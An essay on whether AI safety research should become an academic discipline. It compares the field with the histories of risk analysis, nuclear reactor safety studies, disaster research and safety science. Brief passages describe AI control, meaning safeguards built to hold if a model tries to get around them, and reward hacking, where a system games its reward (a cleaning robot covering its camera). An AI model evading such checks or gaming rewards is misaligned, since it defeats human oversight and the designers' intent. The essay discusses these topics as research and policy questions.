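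Others doubt that such evaluators are independent even with good access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Financial auditors have to meet stricter standards. Gyges also argued that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its review of the July models, but fairly mildly, and nobody yet knows how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a major release.

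### Would tenure help?

Tenure, a permanent university post that is very hard to take away, mainly helps researchers choose their own questions. A tenured mathematician can spend three years on a theorem about AI oversight without a grant, as long as the university pays for research time. But a researcher who wants to train large models needs far more money than a salary provides. A tenured professor's doctoral students and postdocs also need funding, and they don't have tenure.

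Academic status protects a researcher's job more than their freedom to publish. A university is unlikely to fire a tenured professor for embarrassing a company, which is valuable protection for anyone working from public information. But a professor who signed Transluce's agreement would have to obey the same ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The university could refuse to let its staff sign such terms, though the company might then give the access to someone else.

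Tenure does not give professors access to AI models. They can download and test a model without asking anyone if its developer has published the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), but they cannot do this with unreleased models. Britain's factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent because Parliament had given them that right. AI researchers would need a similar law to test unreleased models without the developer's consent, whether or not they worked at a university.

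## Did academic status give the risk sciences influence over decisions?

Freedom to publish a finding doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. Suppose toxicologists discover that a pesticide harms children's brains. The regulator may change how it tests all pesticides, which is an influence on procedure, or ban this one, which is an influence on a particular decision. Neither guarantees a better outcome, because farmers might switch to something just as harmful. Researchers in the risk sciences have greatly influenced procedures and changed some particular decisions, but their effect on outcomes is much harder to demonstrate.

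### Four steps for every chemical

The strongest case of influence is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report by the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Until the mid- to late 1970s, American agencies had no clearly identified scientific method for judging health risks, according to the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The agencies struggled to explain the science behind their decisions when critics challenged them on saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and formaldehyde in home insulation. Congress ordered a study, and a committee of 14 worked on it from October 1981 to January 1983.

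The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. For a factory solvent, scientists first decide whether it can cause cancer (hazard identification). They then estimate how the chance of cancer rises with the amount a person breathes in (dose-response assessment) and find out how much people breathe in (exposure assessment). Finally, they combine these results into an estimate of the risk and explain how uncertain it is (risk characterization). Suppose a career spent breathing one part per million adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer, and the risk is proportional to the dose. If 40,000 workers breathe half that concentration throughout their careers, scientists would predict about two extra cancers.

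Whether to spend $50 million on ventilation to prevent those two cancers is a separate question, which the committee called risk management. It involves law, money and politics as well as science. The committee's first recommendation was to keep the two kinds of question distinct, so that readers could tell a scientific finding from a policy choice. *Relationship of Workshop to NRC's 1983 Red Book Report* (North, 1993), a committee member's recollection, lists other recommendations: that agencies publish a written assessment before making a decision, have outside scientists review it, and follow uniform guidelines. The committee did not want a radical reorganization of the agencies. It thought the basic problem was missing data, which moving scientists to a different office would not supply.

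The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the scheme quickly. It published its own framework in 1984 and began issuing guidelines in 1986, starting with subjects such as cancer and mutations. It still describes the 1983 report's principles as part of its practice. The National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) credited the report with a major influence on how people assess risk. The Academies were praising their own work, but *De-Risking Environmental Law* (Boyd, 2024), a long attack on risk assessment, also calls it the foundation of EPA's major programs on toxic chemicals, pollution and hazardous waste.

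Boyd concludes that risk assessment has mainly served to restrain agencies. EPA has been reassessing the cancer risk from dioxin for more than thirty years, and its estimates have differed by a factor of a thousand. Its assessments of formaldehyde and the solvent trichloroethylene also took decades. EPA took more than ten years to regulate chlorpyrifos, a common pesticide, after evidence appeared that it harmed developing brains, and acted only after repeated court orders. Another study can always reduce uncertainty a little, so opponents of a rule, such as the chemical's maker, can ask for one.

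Boyd is probably right that the procedure made delay easier, but agencies might not have acted sooner without it, since they were already struggling to defend their decisions before 1983. Regulation has also had some large successes in this period. Boyd acknowledges that limits on fine particles in the air have brought many billions of dollars in net benefits, but objects that they still allow more than 100,000 early deaths a year.

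Only six of the 14 members of the committee that wrote the report worked at universities, in fields such as public health, law and political science. The others came from consultancies, a trade union, a chemical company, a conservation group and a federal cancer institute. The committee did have connections to the Society for Risk Analysis. Its members included Joseph Rodricks, an associate editor of the society's journal; Warner North, who later became the society's president; and Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studied how people perceive risk. But Congress had asked for the study, and scientists in the regulatory agencies had been proposing numerical methods for cancer risk since the mid-1970s. Risk analysis had its greatest influence on government when it had a new society and journal but hardly any departments.

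### The reactor safety study

Nuclear regulators wanted numbers for a different reason. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had been embarrassed since 1957 by a report estimating that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Nobody could calculate how likely such an accident was. A 1965 update produced much worse figures, including perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the commission decided not to publish it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study instead.

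*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) draws on a staff member's notebook to show that one of the commission's leaders thought the new study would "bury" the 1957 report. The leaders wanted an outsider to run the study because the agency's credibility was poor, and in 1972 they recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Rasmussen worked only part-time, and Saul Levine, from the commission's staff, helped direct nearly 60 experts. The study cost several million dollars.

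The team's main innovation was to combine fault trees with "event trees". An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Fault trees give the chance that a system will fail. Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency pumps fail in one out of 100 such breaks. The reactor core would then melt once in 100,000 years. If the containment building leaks in one out of ten meltdowns, radioactive gas would escape once in a million years.

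Many experts had assumed that the chance of a meltdown was about 1 in a million per year. The 1974 draft report put it at 1 in 17,000, but also found that most accidents would do less harm than people feared. The greatest danger came from small leaks, human mistakes and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

The public heard a simpler message, which compared nuclear accidents with everyday risks. One commissioner, James Ramey, had wanted these comparisons, and they became the executive summary. When the final report came out in October 1975, Congress had already replaced the old agency with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new commission's press release said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. People know the rate of plane crashes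 from long experience, but Rasmussen's figures for reactors were calculations with large uncertainties.

After a congressman complained, the commission asked seven experts to review the study. Their chairman, Harold Lewis, was a physics professor at Santa Barbara. Two others taught at Princeton and Caltech, and a fourth came from a University of California laboratory. The group reported in 1978 that the method was the best available and that the study had made thinking about reactor safety more rational. But it found that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures and evaded some sound criticisms of its draft, and that the executive summary described the report poorly.

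Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, sent Congress its response four months later. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could now send out copies of the study only with the Lewis group's criticism attached. In the same statement, the commission supported wider use of the method, including to compare designs and decide which problems to study first, but newspapers mostly reported the withdrawal.

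Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a stuck valve let its cooling water escape. The study had warned about small leaks of this kind. It had examined a reactor of a different design and had not predicted the exact sequence, in which operators misunderstood their instruments and switched off pumps they needed. Still, the accident made the study's warnings look far more credible. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the regulator, describes the research that followed on human error, fires and earthquakes. In 1988 the commission issued a rule on plants that lose all their alternating-current power, a danger Rasmussen's team had identified thirteen years earlier. In 1995 it called for more use of probabilistic methods in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed.

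The agency's political troubles led to the study, and an accident restored the study's reputation. Universities provided some of the ideas and some credibility, neither of which required a department of risk analysis. John Garrick had applied fault trees to reactors in his 1968 doctoral dissertation, although the method came from a missile program at Bell Labs. Rasmussen's professorship gave the study an appearance of independence that the agency badly needed. Academic status probably mattered most in the Lewis review, where professors who did not work for the regulator helped persuade it to disown its publicity.

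It is harder to say whether the reactors became safer. A 1990 study of five plants estimated that they were safer than Rasmussen's team had thought, but it used the same kind of calculation as his team had. If Rasmussen's study was meant to reassure the public, it failed, since support for nuclear power declined throughout the 1970s.

Dutch engineers also struggled to get the government to act before a disaster. In the 1930s two civil servants, Van Veen and Wemelsfelder, began using tide statistics to calculate how high the dikes should be. Until then, the custom had been to build them slightly higher than the last flood. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* describes how this work led to a 1939 warning to the government that the dikes in the southwest were inadequate. The engineers repeated the warning soon after the war, and the government again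 did not act, although they worked for the public works department and had access to officials. In 1953 a storm flooded the region and killed more than 1,800 people. The government then based its whole flood policy on probabilities, and it required the dikes on one stretch of coast to be high enough that the sea would reach the top no more than once in 10,000 years.

### Staying out of politics

Influencing a particular decision usually means taking a side, which the Society for Risk Analysis has been reluctant to do. In its early days it declared itself "religiously neutral" on controversial issues. Its tax status, the same as a trade association's, would have allowed it to lobby. But its members came from industry, government and universities, and its leaders feared that a public position would split the membership.

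In the mid-1980s the council of the Society for Risk Analysis refused a request to send a witness to testify only on the science in a court case, because even that would seem to favor one side. According to the Society's history, a committee under Ann Fisher spent over a year setting out the arguments for and against policy statements. Members were supposed to vote in 1994, but the historians found no sign that they did. From 1995 the Society instead arranged briefings for congressional staff, where members spoke for themselves.

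Some members thought this was too timid. At a discussion in 1999, Bernard Goldstein, who had just won the Society's award for distinguished achievement, warned about "failing to make ourselves relevant". Slovic replied in effect that neutrality was sensible. His research suggested that scientists' views on risk depend partly on whether they work in industry or at a university, and on how equal they think society should be. If so, the Society could expect bitter fights over any position it took. The Society agreed on general principles in 2000, but by the end of that year it had still not decided whether to take positions on policy.

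This caution may have contributed to the poor standing that Charnley and Ahearne complained about at the time. Legislators' staff and regulators had repeatedly asked the Society for its opinion, and its leaders had always declined. That may have kept the Society together, but it also meant giving up chances to be recognized. John Graham gained far more direct power over American regulation by taking a job in the White House than the Society did through its briefings.

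The International Risk Governance Council tried to advise governments without becoming a campaign group. The Swiss government helped set it up in Geneva in 2003, and companies such as the insurer Swiss Re and the French electricity company EDF also helped pay for it. Officials, executives and academics met to discuss new dangers, and the council published advice on subjects from nanotechnology to space debris. In 2010 its board was uncomfortable about endorsing a report on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, so the council published it under the authors' names.

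In 2012, after the Swiss government reviewed the value of the International Risk Governance Council, the council moved to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, which then provided most of its money. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025) write in *The International Risk Governance Council* that being both an academic body and an international think tank made it harder for the council to attract other funding. The council closed in 2023, and the risk centers at EPFL and its sister university in Zurich have also closed.

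Morgan and colleagues, who all took part in the council's work, admit that its impact is hard to measure. Their best evidence concerns procedures. Many professional guidelines cite the council's general framework for dealing with risk, and Chinese researchers have applied it to problems as different as pollution and campus bullying. Morgan and colleagues also report that Liu Yanhua, a Chinese vice minister and member of the council's board, later used its approach to examine climate risks as chair of an official expert committee. This example shows that one well-placed person brought the approach into government, but not what the government did differently as a result.

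### Knowing more and losing more

In 2001 the geographers Gilbert White, Robert Kates and Ian Burton asked why property losses from natural hazards kept rising although people knew much more about the hazards. Their article, *Knowing Better and Losing Even More*, considered four explanations. Researchers may still be ignorant of something important. They may have the knowledge, but nobody uses it properly. People may use it well, but the results take a long time to appear. Or people may use it well, but population, wealth and vulnerability grow faster than protection does.

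Rising disaster losses alone don't show that researchers lacked influence. Suppose a coastal town adopts a better building code after a hurricane. The code applies only to new houses, so existing houses will remain vulnerable for decades. Meanwhile, the population doubles and people build more expensive homes. The next hurricane could easily cause more damage than the last, even if every builder obeyed the code. White, Kates and Burton also noted that deaths had been falling while property losses rose, so whether the field looks successful depends on which of the two one counts.

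Officials do sometimes ignore good research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they largely ignored the finding that panic is rare, according to *The Politics of Producing Social Science Disaster Knowledge*. Its author, Stehrenberger, also sees the influence of early disaster research in governments' treatment of the pandemic as a short emergency. If Stehrenberger is right, officials neglected one of the field's best findings and used a weaker idea, that disasters are short, which suited tornadoes. This is a historian's judgment rather than a count of decisions, and a finding about explosions and storms might not apply fully to a disease that lasts for years. Still, an official who expects panic may be tempted to withhold bad news from people who could use it.

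The researchers' own habits may have limited their influence. Quarantelli described sitting beside a civil defense director during a disaster when the director asked him what to do. He was tempted to answer, but his team's rule was to observe and not advise. The rule protected the research, since a team that gives advice ends up studying its own effects, but it also meant withholding practical knowledge when someone was ready to use it.

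### Expertise at work

Safety researchers may have had too much influence on how workplaces manage safety. In *When safety science meets the practitioners* (2014), Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen drew on studies of Norwegian shipping and railways. They argued that standard safety management systems can push aside what workers know about their own ships and tracks. These systems use general terms that suit any industry, so people who know those terms, such as consultants and safety managers, gain authority over people who know the job.

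Suppose an experienced deckhand knows that one winch on a ship jerks in cold weather, and the crew used to warn newcomers about it. The company then introduces a checklist for its whole fleet, with no place for hazards specific to one ship. An auditor can confirm that the crew completed the checklist, but not that anyone mentioned the winch. Safety science has changed the procedure, but the ship may be slightly more dangerous than before.

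Formal safety knowledge is sometimes more useful than practical knowledge. A crew can work beside a hazard for so long that they stop noticing it, and an outsider with a checklist may spot it at once. Written rules also help a new worker whose colleagues are too busy to explain anything. But the profession's success had a drawback, because laws in Britain and elsewhere gave safety specialists a formal role in companies, while the deckhand's knowledge got no such legal status.

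Research that makes work simpler for companies also seems to spread more easily than research that makes it harder. Risk matrices, for example, remained standard despite their known flaws. A safety manager can start using one in an afternoon, but giving it up means finding a replacement, retraining staff and perhaps explaining to a regulator why the old ratings were wrong.

### Who has changed the rules for AI?

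AI safety researchers have already influenced companies and governments without having their own university departments. Inside companies, the people who test a model may work in the same office as those who decide whether to release it. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger safeguards against misuse. Company policy required these protections for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could do this, although tests had not proved that it could.

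Anthropic's own staff made that judgment, with help from outside specialists. The research affected a decision immediately, while the work of EPA's dioxin scientists had not affected one after thirty years. But Anthropic had written the policy and judged the evidence, and it could later change the policy or its judgment. A professor outside the company who had reached the same conclusion could not have forced it to act.

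The British government's AI Security Institute took up an idea from a small nonprofit in about a year, without the help of a journal, society or university. In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research in California proposed "AI control", which means designing safeguards that would still work if a model tried to get around them. For example, a weaker but more trusted model might check a stronger model's code before anyone runs it. In January 2025 researchers from the institute and Redwood published *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, which outlined how a developer could argue that such safeguards were good enough. The institute also formed its own control team.

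Professors played a larger role in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, led the work. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and that the state collect reports of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

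Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, already had a narrower one before the legislature, mainly about whistleblowers and public computing. In July, citing the experts' report, Wiener expanded it to require large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025. This is good evidence that the report changed the text of a law, although Newsom had asked the experts for advice and probably wanted a bill he could sign. The two professors had made their reputations in computer science and mathematics.

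## Do the histories fit AI safety, and what do its own researchers argue?

AI safety researchers have gained influence without departments of their own, so it isn't obvious that they need them. They have argued about universities for years, mostly on web forums. Many participants are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's donors have funded much of the field.

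### Leech's estimate

Effective altruists often prioritized AI safety because so few people seemed to work on it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put the number at fewer than 100 in 2017. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, thought such figures ignored university researchers whose work would help with alignment even if they never used the word. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Leech tried to estimate how much they contributed.

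Leech started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, somewhere between 84,000 and 103,000, and narrowed it down with four percentages:

- C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable.
- S is the share that makes current systems safer.
- CS is the share of capability research that also helps with current safety.
- SL is the share of current safety work that also helps to control very advanced AI.

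The relevant share of the field is then (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

Suppose there are 90,000 researchers, with 80 percent of the work on capabilities and 5 percent on current safety. Suppose also that 5 percent of the capabilities work helps with current safety, and that a tenth of all current safety work carries over to advanced AI. Then 0.4 percent of all work carries over from capabilities and 0.5 percent from current safety, which together equal the work of 810 researchers. Leech then assumed that such work is 80 percent less useful than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 162. That is more than the roughly 110 researchers in a 2019 roundup of work by effective altruists and people close to them. But if only a hundredth of current safety work carries over, the total falls to 16.

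These percentages are invented, but Leech's were also guesses, and Leech told readers not to trust the model's average results. Leech concluded only that academics contributed at least roughly as much as effective altruists did.

A commenter named Buck gave Leech about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right, and guessed that effective altruists did around 70 percent of the valuable work. In the example above, his 70 percent figure would mean discounting the academics' work by about 94 percent instead of 80. Buck thought alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else rarely help with its core problems. Another commenter drew a comparison with animal welfare, which is still neglected although a huge number of academics study animals.

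Leech's examples slightly support the critics' case. They include nine useful academic ideas from about two decades, such as inverse reinforcement learning (working out what someone wants from how they act). But Leech also thought effective altruists had produced two more significant ideas in 2019 alone.

Leech expected universities to do more safety work over time, and perhaps eventually far more than the effective altruists. Both groups have grown since. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About a fifth of the technical researchers on McAleese's list belong to university groups. But the list covers only organizations known for AI safety, and a commenter who works on technical safety at a university said it misses many academics.

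Leech left companies out of the model because their work was harder to estimate and a lower bound didn't need it. Leech mentioned that commercial AI research seemed to be only about a tenth as large as academic research, judging by the number of papers. Leech's treatment of companies has dated most. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared six leading American universities with five AI companies. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities published 795 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies published 383. Leech was right that academics would get involved, but the companies became more influential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

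### More researchers, credit and respect

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 forum post, argued that AI safety should become a respected academic field. It admitted that universities are slow, bureaucratic and obsessed with credentials, but argued that they also have experts and mentors, and that the public relies on them to tell science from quackery. It also argued that vague problems were putting off excellent researchers, and that having to publish papers would force the field to make its problems concrete.

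AI safety can attract more researchers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its first round of alignment grants, and funded 60. Disaster studies gives reason to hope that universities can turn such interest into careers, since a single center's students spread the field across the United States. But most of those students made their careers in ordinary sociology departments, and the applicants to the British program likewise needed only a grant, not a department of AI safety.

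A commenter named Steven preferred funding particular projects to endowing professorships. Steven suspected that a university would take a donor's money for a chair in the safety of very advanced AI, let its professors carry on as before and use the new term in its press releases. The safety science chair at Delft partly answers this concern, because it produced a lasting group that worked on safety. But Dutch companies and agencies needed people trained in safety and would probably have noticed if the chair had produced none. AI safety has fewer outside employers who could check.

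Advocates also want careful work to earn more credit. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* pointed out that reviewers at a big machine learning conference may make useful comments, but rarely the ones an alignment researcher would make. Risk analysts had a similar complaint in the 1970s, and their journal largely solved it. But the journal didn't put an end to bad methods. Companies kept using risk matrices after it published a strong case against them.

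Some researchers may not want the credit. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025), the computer scientist David Krueger lists among the usual reasons for not publishing that researchers are too busy, don't know how to write a machine learning paper, or already have everyone they want to talk to as colleagues. A journal can help researchers write papers, but it offers little to those who don't want new readers.

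That last reason also makes advocates worry about legitimacy. Transformer, whose main funder is one of the field's biggest donors, described a community in which researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, friends and homes. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, said academics had regarded the community with the suspicion they might feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers from AI safety kept reinventing existing methods because they ignored the mainstream conferences.

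*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code for researchers that would not require an academic department. It draws on a 2024 study of the community by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that members relied heavily on trust and reputation, and who saw a risk that members would all come to think alike. To address these problems, the code would require researchers to share their materials and document their claims so that outsiders could challenge them.

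The three histories give little evidence that becoming a discipline brings legitimacy. Risk analysis changed American regulation when it had almost no departments, while safety science still seemed marginal after forty years of having professorships. Individual appointments have done more for legitimacy. For example, the nuclear regulator recruited an MIT professor partly because the public didn't trust the agency.

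### Do journals reward the wrong problems?

Several people in the 2022 debate thought academic publishing would do harm. One of them, Simon, wrote that universities might solve alignment in 100 years, "but we need it in 10". Academics need papers, so they pick subproblems they can finish quickly with current models, and nobody gets to the central difficulties.

Some evidence suggests that the literature leans toward work that is easy to write up. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a large yearly survey, says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". The *Shallow Review* website lists 24 research agendas that deal with specifying human values, but only six on corrigibility, which means getting an advanced system to accept correction or shutdown. These counts don't prove that researchers neglect corrigibility, since one agenda may occupy fifty people and another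 only one. Many of the agendas also come from companies and nonprofits, so universities aren't solely responsible for any imbalance.

The post's author replied that some chasing of easy targets would be better than having no way to measure progress, and that breakthroughs come from people who understand a problem in detail. A journal can also choose what it rewards. MacKinlay and colleagues write that the Alignment Journal welcomes even failed attempts to put an idea into mathematics, provided the authors can explain why the attempts failed. Such a paper could save the next researcher a year of work, but few conferences would take it.

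Researchers outside universities still face pressure to choose convenient problems. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6 percent of the universities' papers. They also found that only academics were still paying attention to bias, which is awkward for a company to study in its own product.

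Safety science supports the objection, because its researchers kept publishing case studies that applied one accident model or another instead of doing the harder studies that might have shown which model was better. Stavanger is evidence against it, because the university paid for its professors' research time, which let them work on general questions about risk. The danger comes less from academic status than from jobs that depend on publishing papers steadily, and most young academics have such jobs.

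### A field without agreed problems

Some critics call AI safety "preparadigmatic", a term that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and describes a science whose members don't yet share a set of problems, methods or examples of good work. The 2022 post urged researchers to leave this stage by adopting some paradigms, even several at once. Steven answered that nobody had chosen the situation and that wishing wouldn't end it, because someone still had to find the right paradigms.

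Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that named five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that gets points for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when checking everything it does would take too long.

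*Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to choose from a public repository of open problems and start with the simplest interesting case. A companion collection contains computer-checked proofs and verdicts on proposed solutions. *Disagreements about Alignment* argues that the field needs researchers to explain what each agenda assumes and how it is supposed to prevent harm, but doesn't need them all to pursue similar research.

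The three histories undercut the objection less than they first seem to, because their disagreements were mainly about definitions. Universities taught risk analysis even though risk analysts couldn't define risk, and disaster studies even though researchers argued for forty years about what a disaster is. Two safety researchers who can't agree on what an accident is can still count how many workers burned their hands this year and see whether a new guard brings the number down.

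Alignment researchers may disagree about whether a result is progress at all. If someone found a way to stop today's chatbots from lying, one colleague might think the method will work on much more capable systems, while another might think those systems will be so different that the result is worthless. Simon took roughly the second view in 2022, predicting that very advanced AI wouldn't use transformers, the design behind today's language models. A hiring committee that included both colleagues would have trouble ranking the candidates. The mathematical problems are useful here because people who disagree about a theorem's importance can at least agree on whether the proof is correct.

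### Cutting safety off from the builders

A separate department might also isolate safety researchers from the people who design AI systems. The researchers would have their own seminars and students, and the designers would attend other seminars and not be taught safety.

Academics and company researchers already work fairly separately. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) compared the number of AI papers the two groups wrote together with the number expected if authors had teamed up at random. In a typical month, the actual number was 23% to 37% of the expected number, and this share stayed fairly stable as the total number of papers grew. The figures cover AI research in general, so the gap in AI safety may be larger or smaller. Departments of AI safety didn't exist, so they can't have caused the gap, but they might widen it.

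Delft had a separate safety group and still made process safety a required course for its chemical engineers. A university could likewise have a few specialists in AI safety and also teach some of the subject to every computer science student.

There is also a case for keeping AI safety somewhat separate from computer science. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that software engineers and computer scientists dominate the field and naturally treat safety as a technical problem. Someone trained in safety science would also ask who can delay a product launch, and what happens to an employee who tries. A department inside computer science may never hire someone with that training.

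### Three months at the frontier

Speed is the most obvious difference between AI safety and the older fields. Risk analysis went from an idea in Stockholm to the first issue of its journal in about two years, but in 2018 the field's leaders were still complaining that funders left it off their lists of sciences. Stavanger took about fifteen years to go from its first safety course to the right to award doctorates.

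When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the most advanced models scored under 1 percent. Later that year, the best verified score on the test's standard setup reached 79 percent. A student who started a doctorate that fall will probably finish in about 2031. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

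This weakens the case for departments and degrees, at least for anyone who expects the worst dangers within a few years. Leech, who was more hopeful about universities than most effective altruists, also thought that people with very short timelines should do something other than pursue an academic career. The case for a journal and regular meetings is weakened less, because researchers can set them up in a year or two.

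But the problems of a fast-moving technology can still last a long time. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* points out that new technologies have often needed many decades to acquire effective safety practices. American regulators were still assessing dioxin after thirty years. If AI remains dangerous for that long, the field will need people in their thirties who learned the subject properly.

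### A few companies own the systems

Safety researchers have always needed permission to enter workplaces, but if one refinery turns them away, they can try another. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a researcher who annoys two or three of them may have nowhere else to do the research.

Those companies also have records that nobody else can see, including users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and the data they use to adjust their models. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation out of a million, its developer can search the logs for such cases. A professor without the logs would have to hold about a million conversations to expect to find one.

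Company researchers have the data but can't always talk about it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that people in industry are often not free to discuss the weak spots in their employer's products, and cites Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble avoided some projects.

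This changes the form a discipline should take, but it hardly weakens the case for having one. Academics can do a good deal of AI research with models that anyone may download, and the magazine makes the same point about security research. Their other research needs access that companies control, and a single professor would struggle to refuse a company's terms. A learned society might do better, because if most qualified evaluators belonged to it and agreed not to accept a ban on publishing, a company couldn't easily find someone who would. The founders of the Society for Risk Analysis did something similar on a small scale when they insisted on keeping control of their journal's editorial policy and copyright.

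### No accidents to count

There are no records of AI systems causing human extinction or taking over a country, but a decade without such a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If a catastrophe had a 26 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would still be about one in twenty. Ten safe years are therefore strong evidence only against yearly risks above 26 percent. Even that conclusion assumes that the systems stay the same, but AI systems keep changing.

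AI safety researchers can still learn from other industries' disasters about how organizations fail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for AI systems, draws on aviation, nuclear power, manufacturing and finance. It warns of constant rush, bad incentives, compliance for show and standards that are easy to game. An AI company can have all of these problems without having had a disaster, but the comparison with other industries can't show how likely one is.

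Risk analysts had a similar difficulty with reactors. Rasmussen's team had hardly any meltdowns to count, so it worked from smaller failures, such as stuck valves. AI researchers can also study small failures, but a new model may fail differently from the last one, whereas valves usually break in much the same way. Any estimate they made of the risk of an AI catastrophe would probably be even less reliable than the estimates for the ammonia plant.

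Still, AI safety's lack of an accident record does little to strengthen or weaken the case for a discipline. Researchers in companies and nonprofits don't have one either. Having many accidents to study also didn't make safety science rigorous, since it had more of them than risk analysis did and still tested few of its theories.

### When models write the papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by AI. If the Alignment Journal received that many papers at once and wanted three reviews of each, it would need 2,166 reviews, or nearly two from each of the 1,233 repeat safety authors whom Roytburg and Miller counted. At the $3,000 a paper that the journal's founders consider reasonable, the reviews would cost about $2.2 million. Finding the reviewers might be harder than finding the money. In a 2016 survey that the journal's organizers cite, 75 percent of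 editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to agree to review.

AI-written papers have already reached safety research. *An Analysis of AI-Generated Content* ran submissions to an interpretability workshop through a program that detects AI writing. Papers with a single author, and papers by people who were first author on several, tended to contain more AI writing than average. The program measures only style, so its results don't show whether a model also did the research. In *Mirror*, an automated journal, language models conduct and write up all the research, which is about language models.

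AI can also help with reviewing. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one clearly labeled AI review, with no score and no vote. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. Survey respondents rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. But 49.4 percent of reviewers said the AI had missed things a person would catch, and only 13.8 percent said it had changed their evaluation. The AI also nitpicked, and it was weakest at judging whether a paper was new or important.

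Another large conference, ICLR, tried using AI to improve human reviews in 2025. An AI program read more than 20,000 of them and privately suggested changes where a comment was vague or rude, or where the paper had already answered it. About 27 percent of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews. Judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 percent of the time.

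The Alignment Journal's organizers plan to use AI to flag errors that an editor can check quickly, and to suggest reviewers from neighboring fields. They may also buy a specialized AI report on each paper for about $30. Human reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it couldn't influence their first opinion.

If papers become easy to produce in bulk, one of the arguments for academic status weakens, because the field needs fewer doctoral students to write papers and more people who can tell which ones matter. For example, in October the Alignment Journal had a theorem about panels of AI reviewers under review. A computer could check the theorem, but it couldn't check whether real AI reviewers would vote the way the theorem assumes.

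So automated research changes what universities should train people to do. A doctoral program in AI safety might ask students to repeat other people's experiments and challenge their assumptions, and give them less credit for publishing many papers. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that reviewers who rely on AI will gradually lose the ability to review papers themselves. Students could be worse off, since they may never have learned how.
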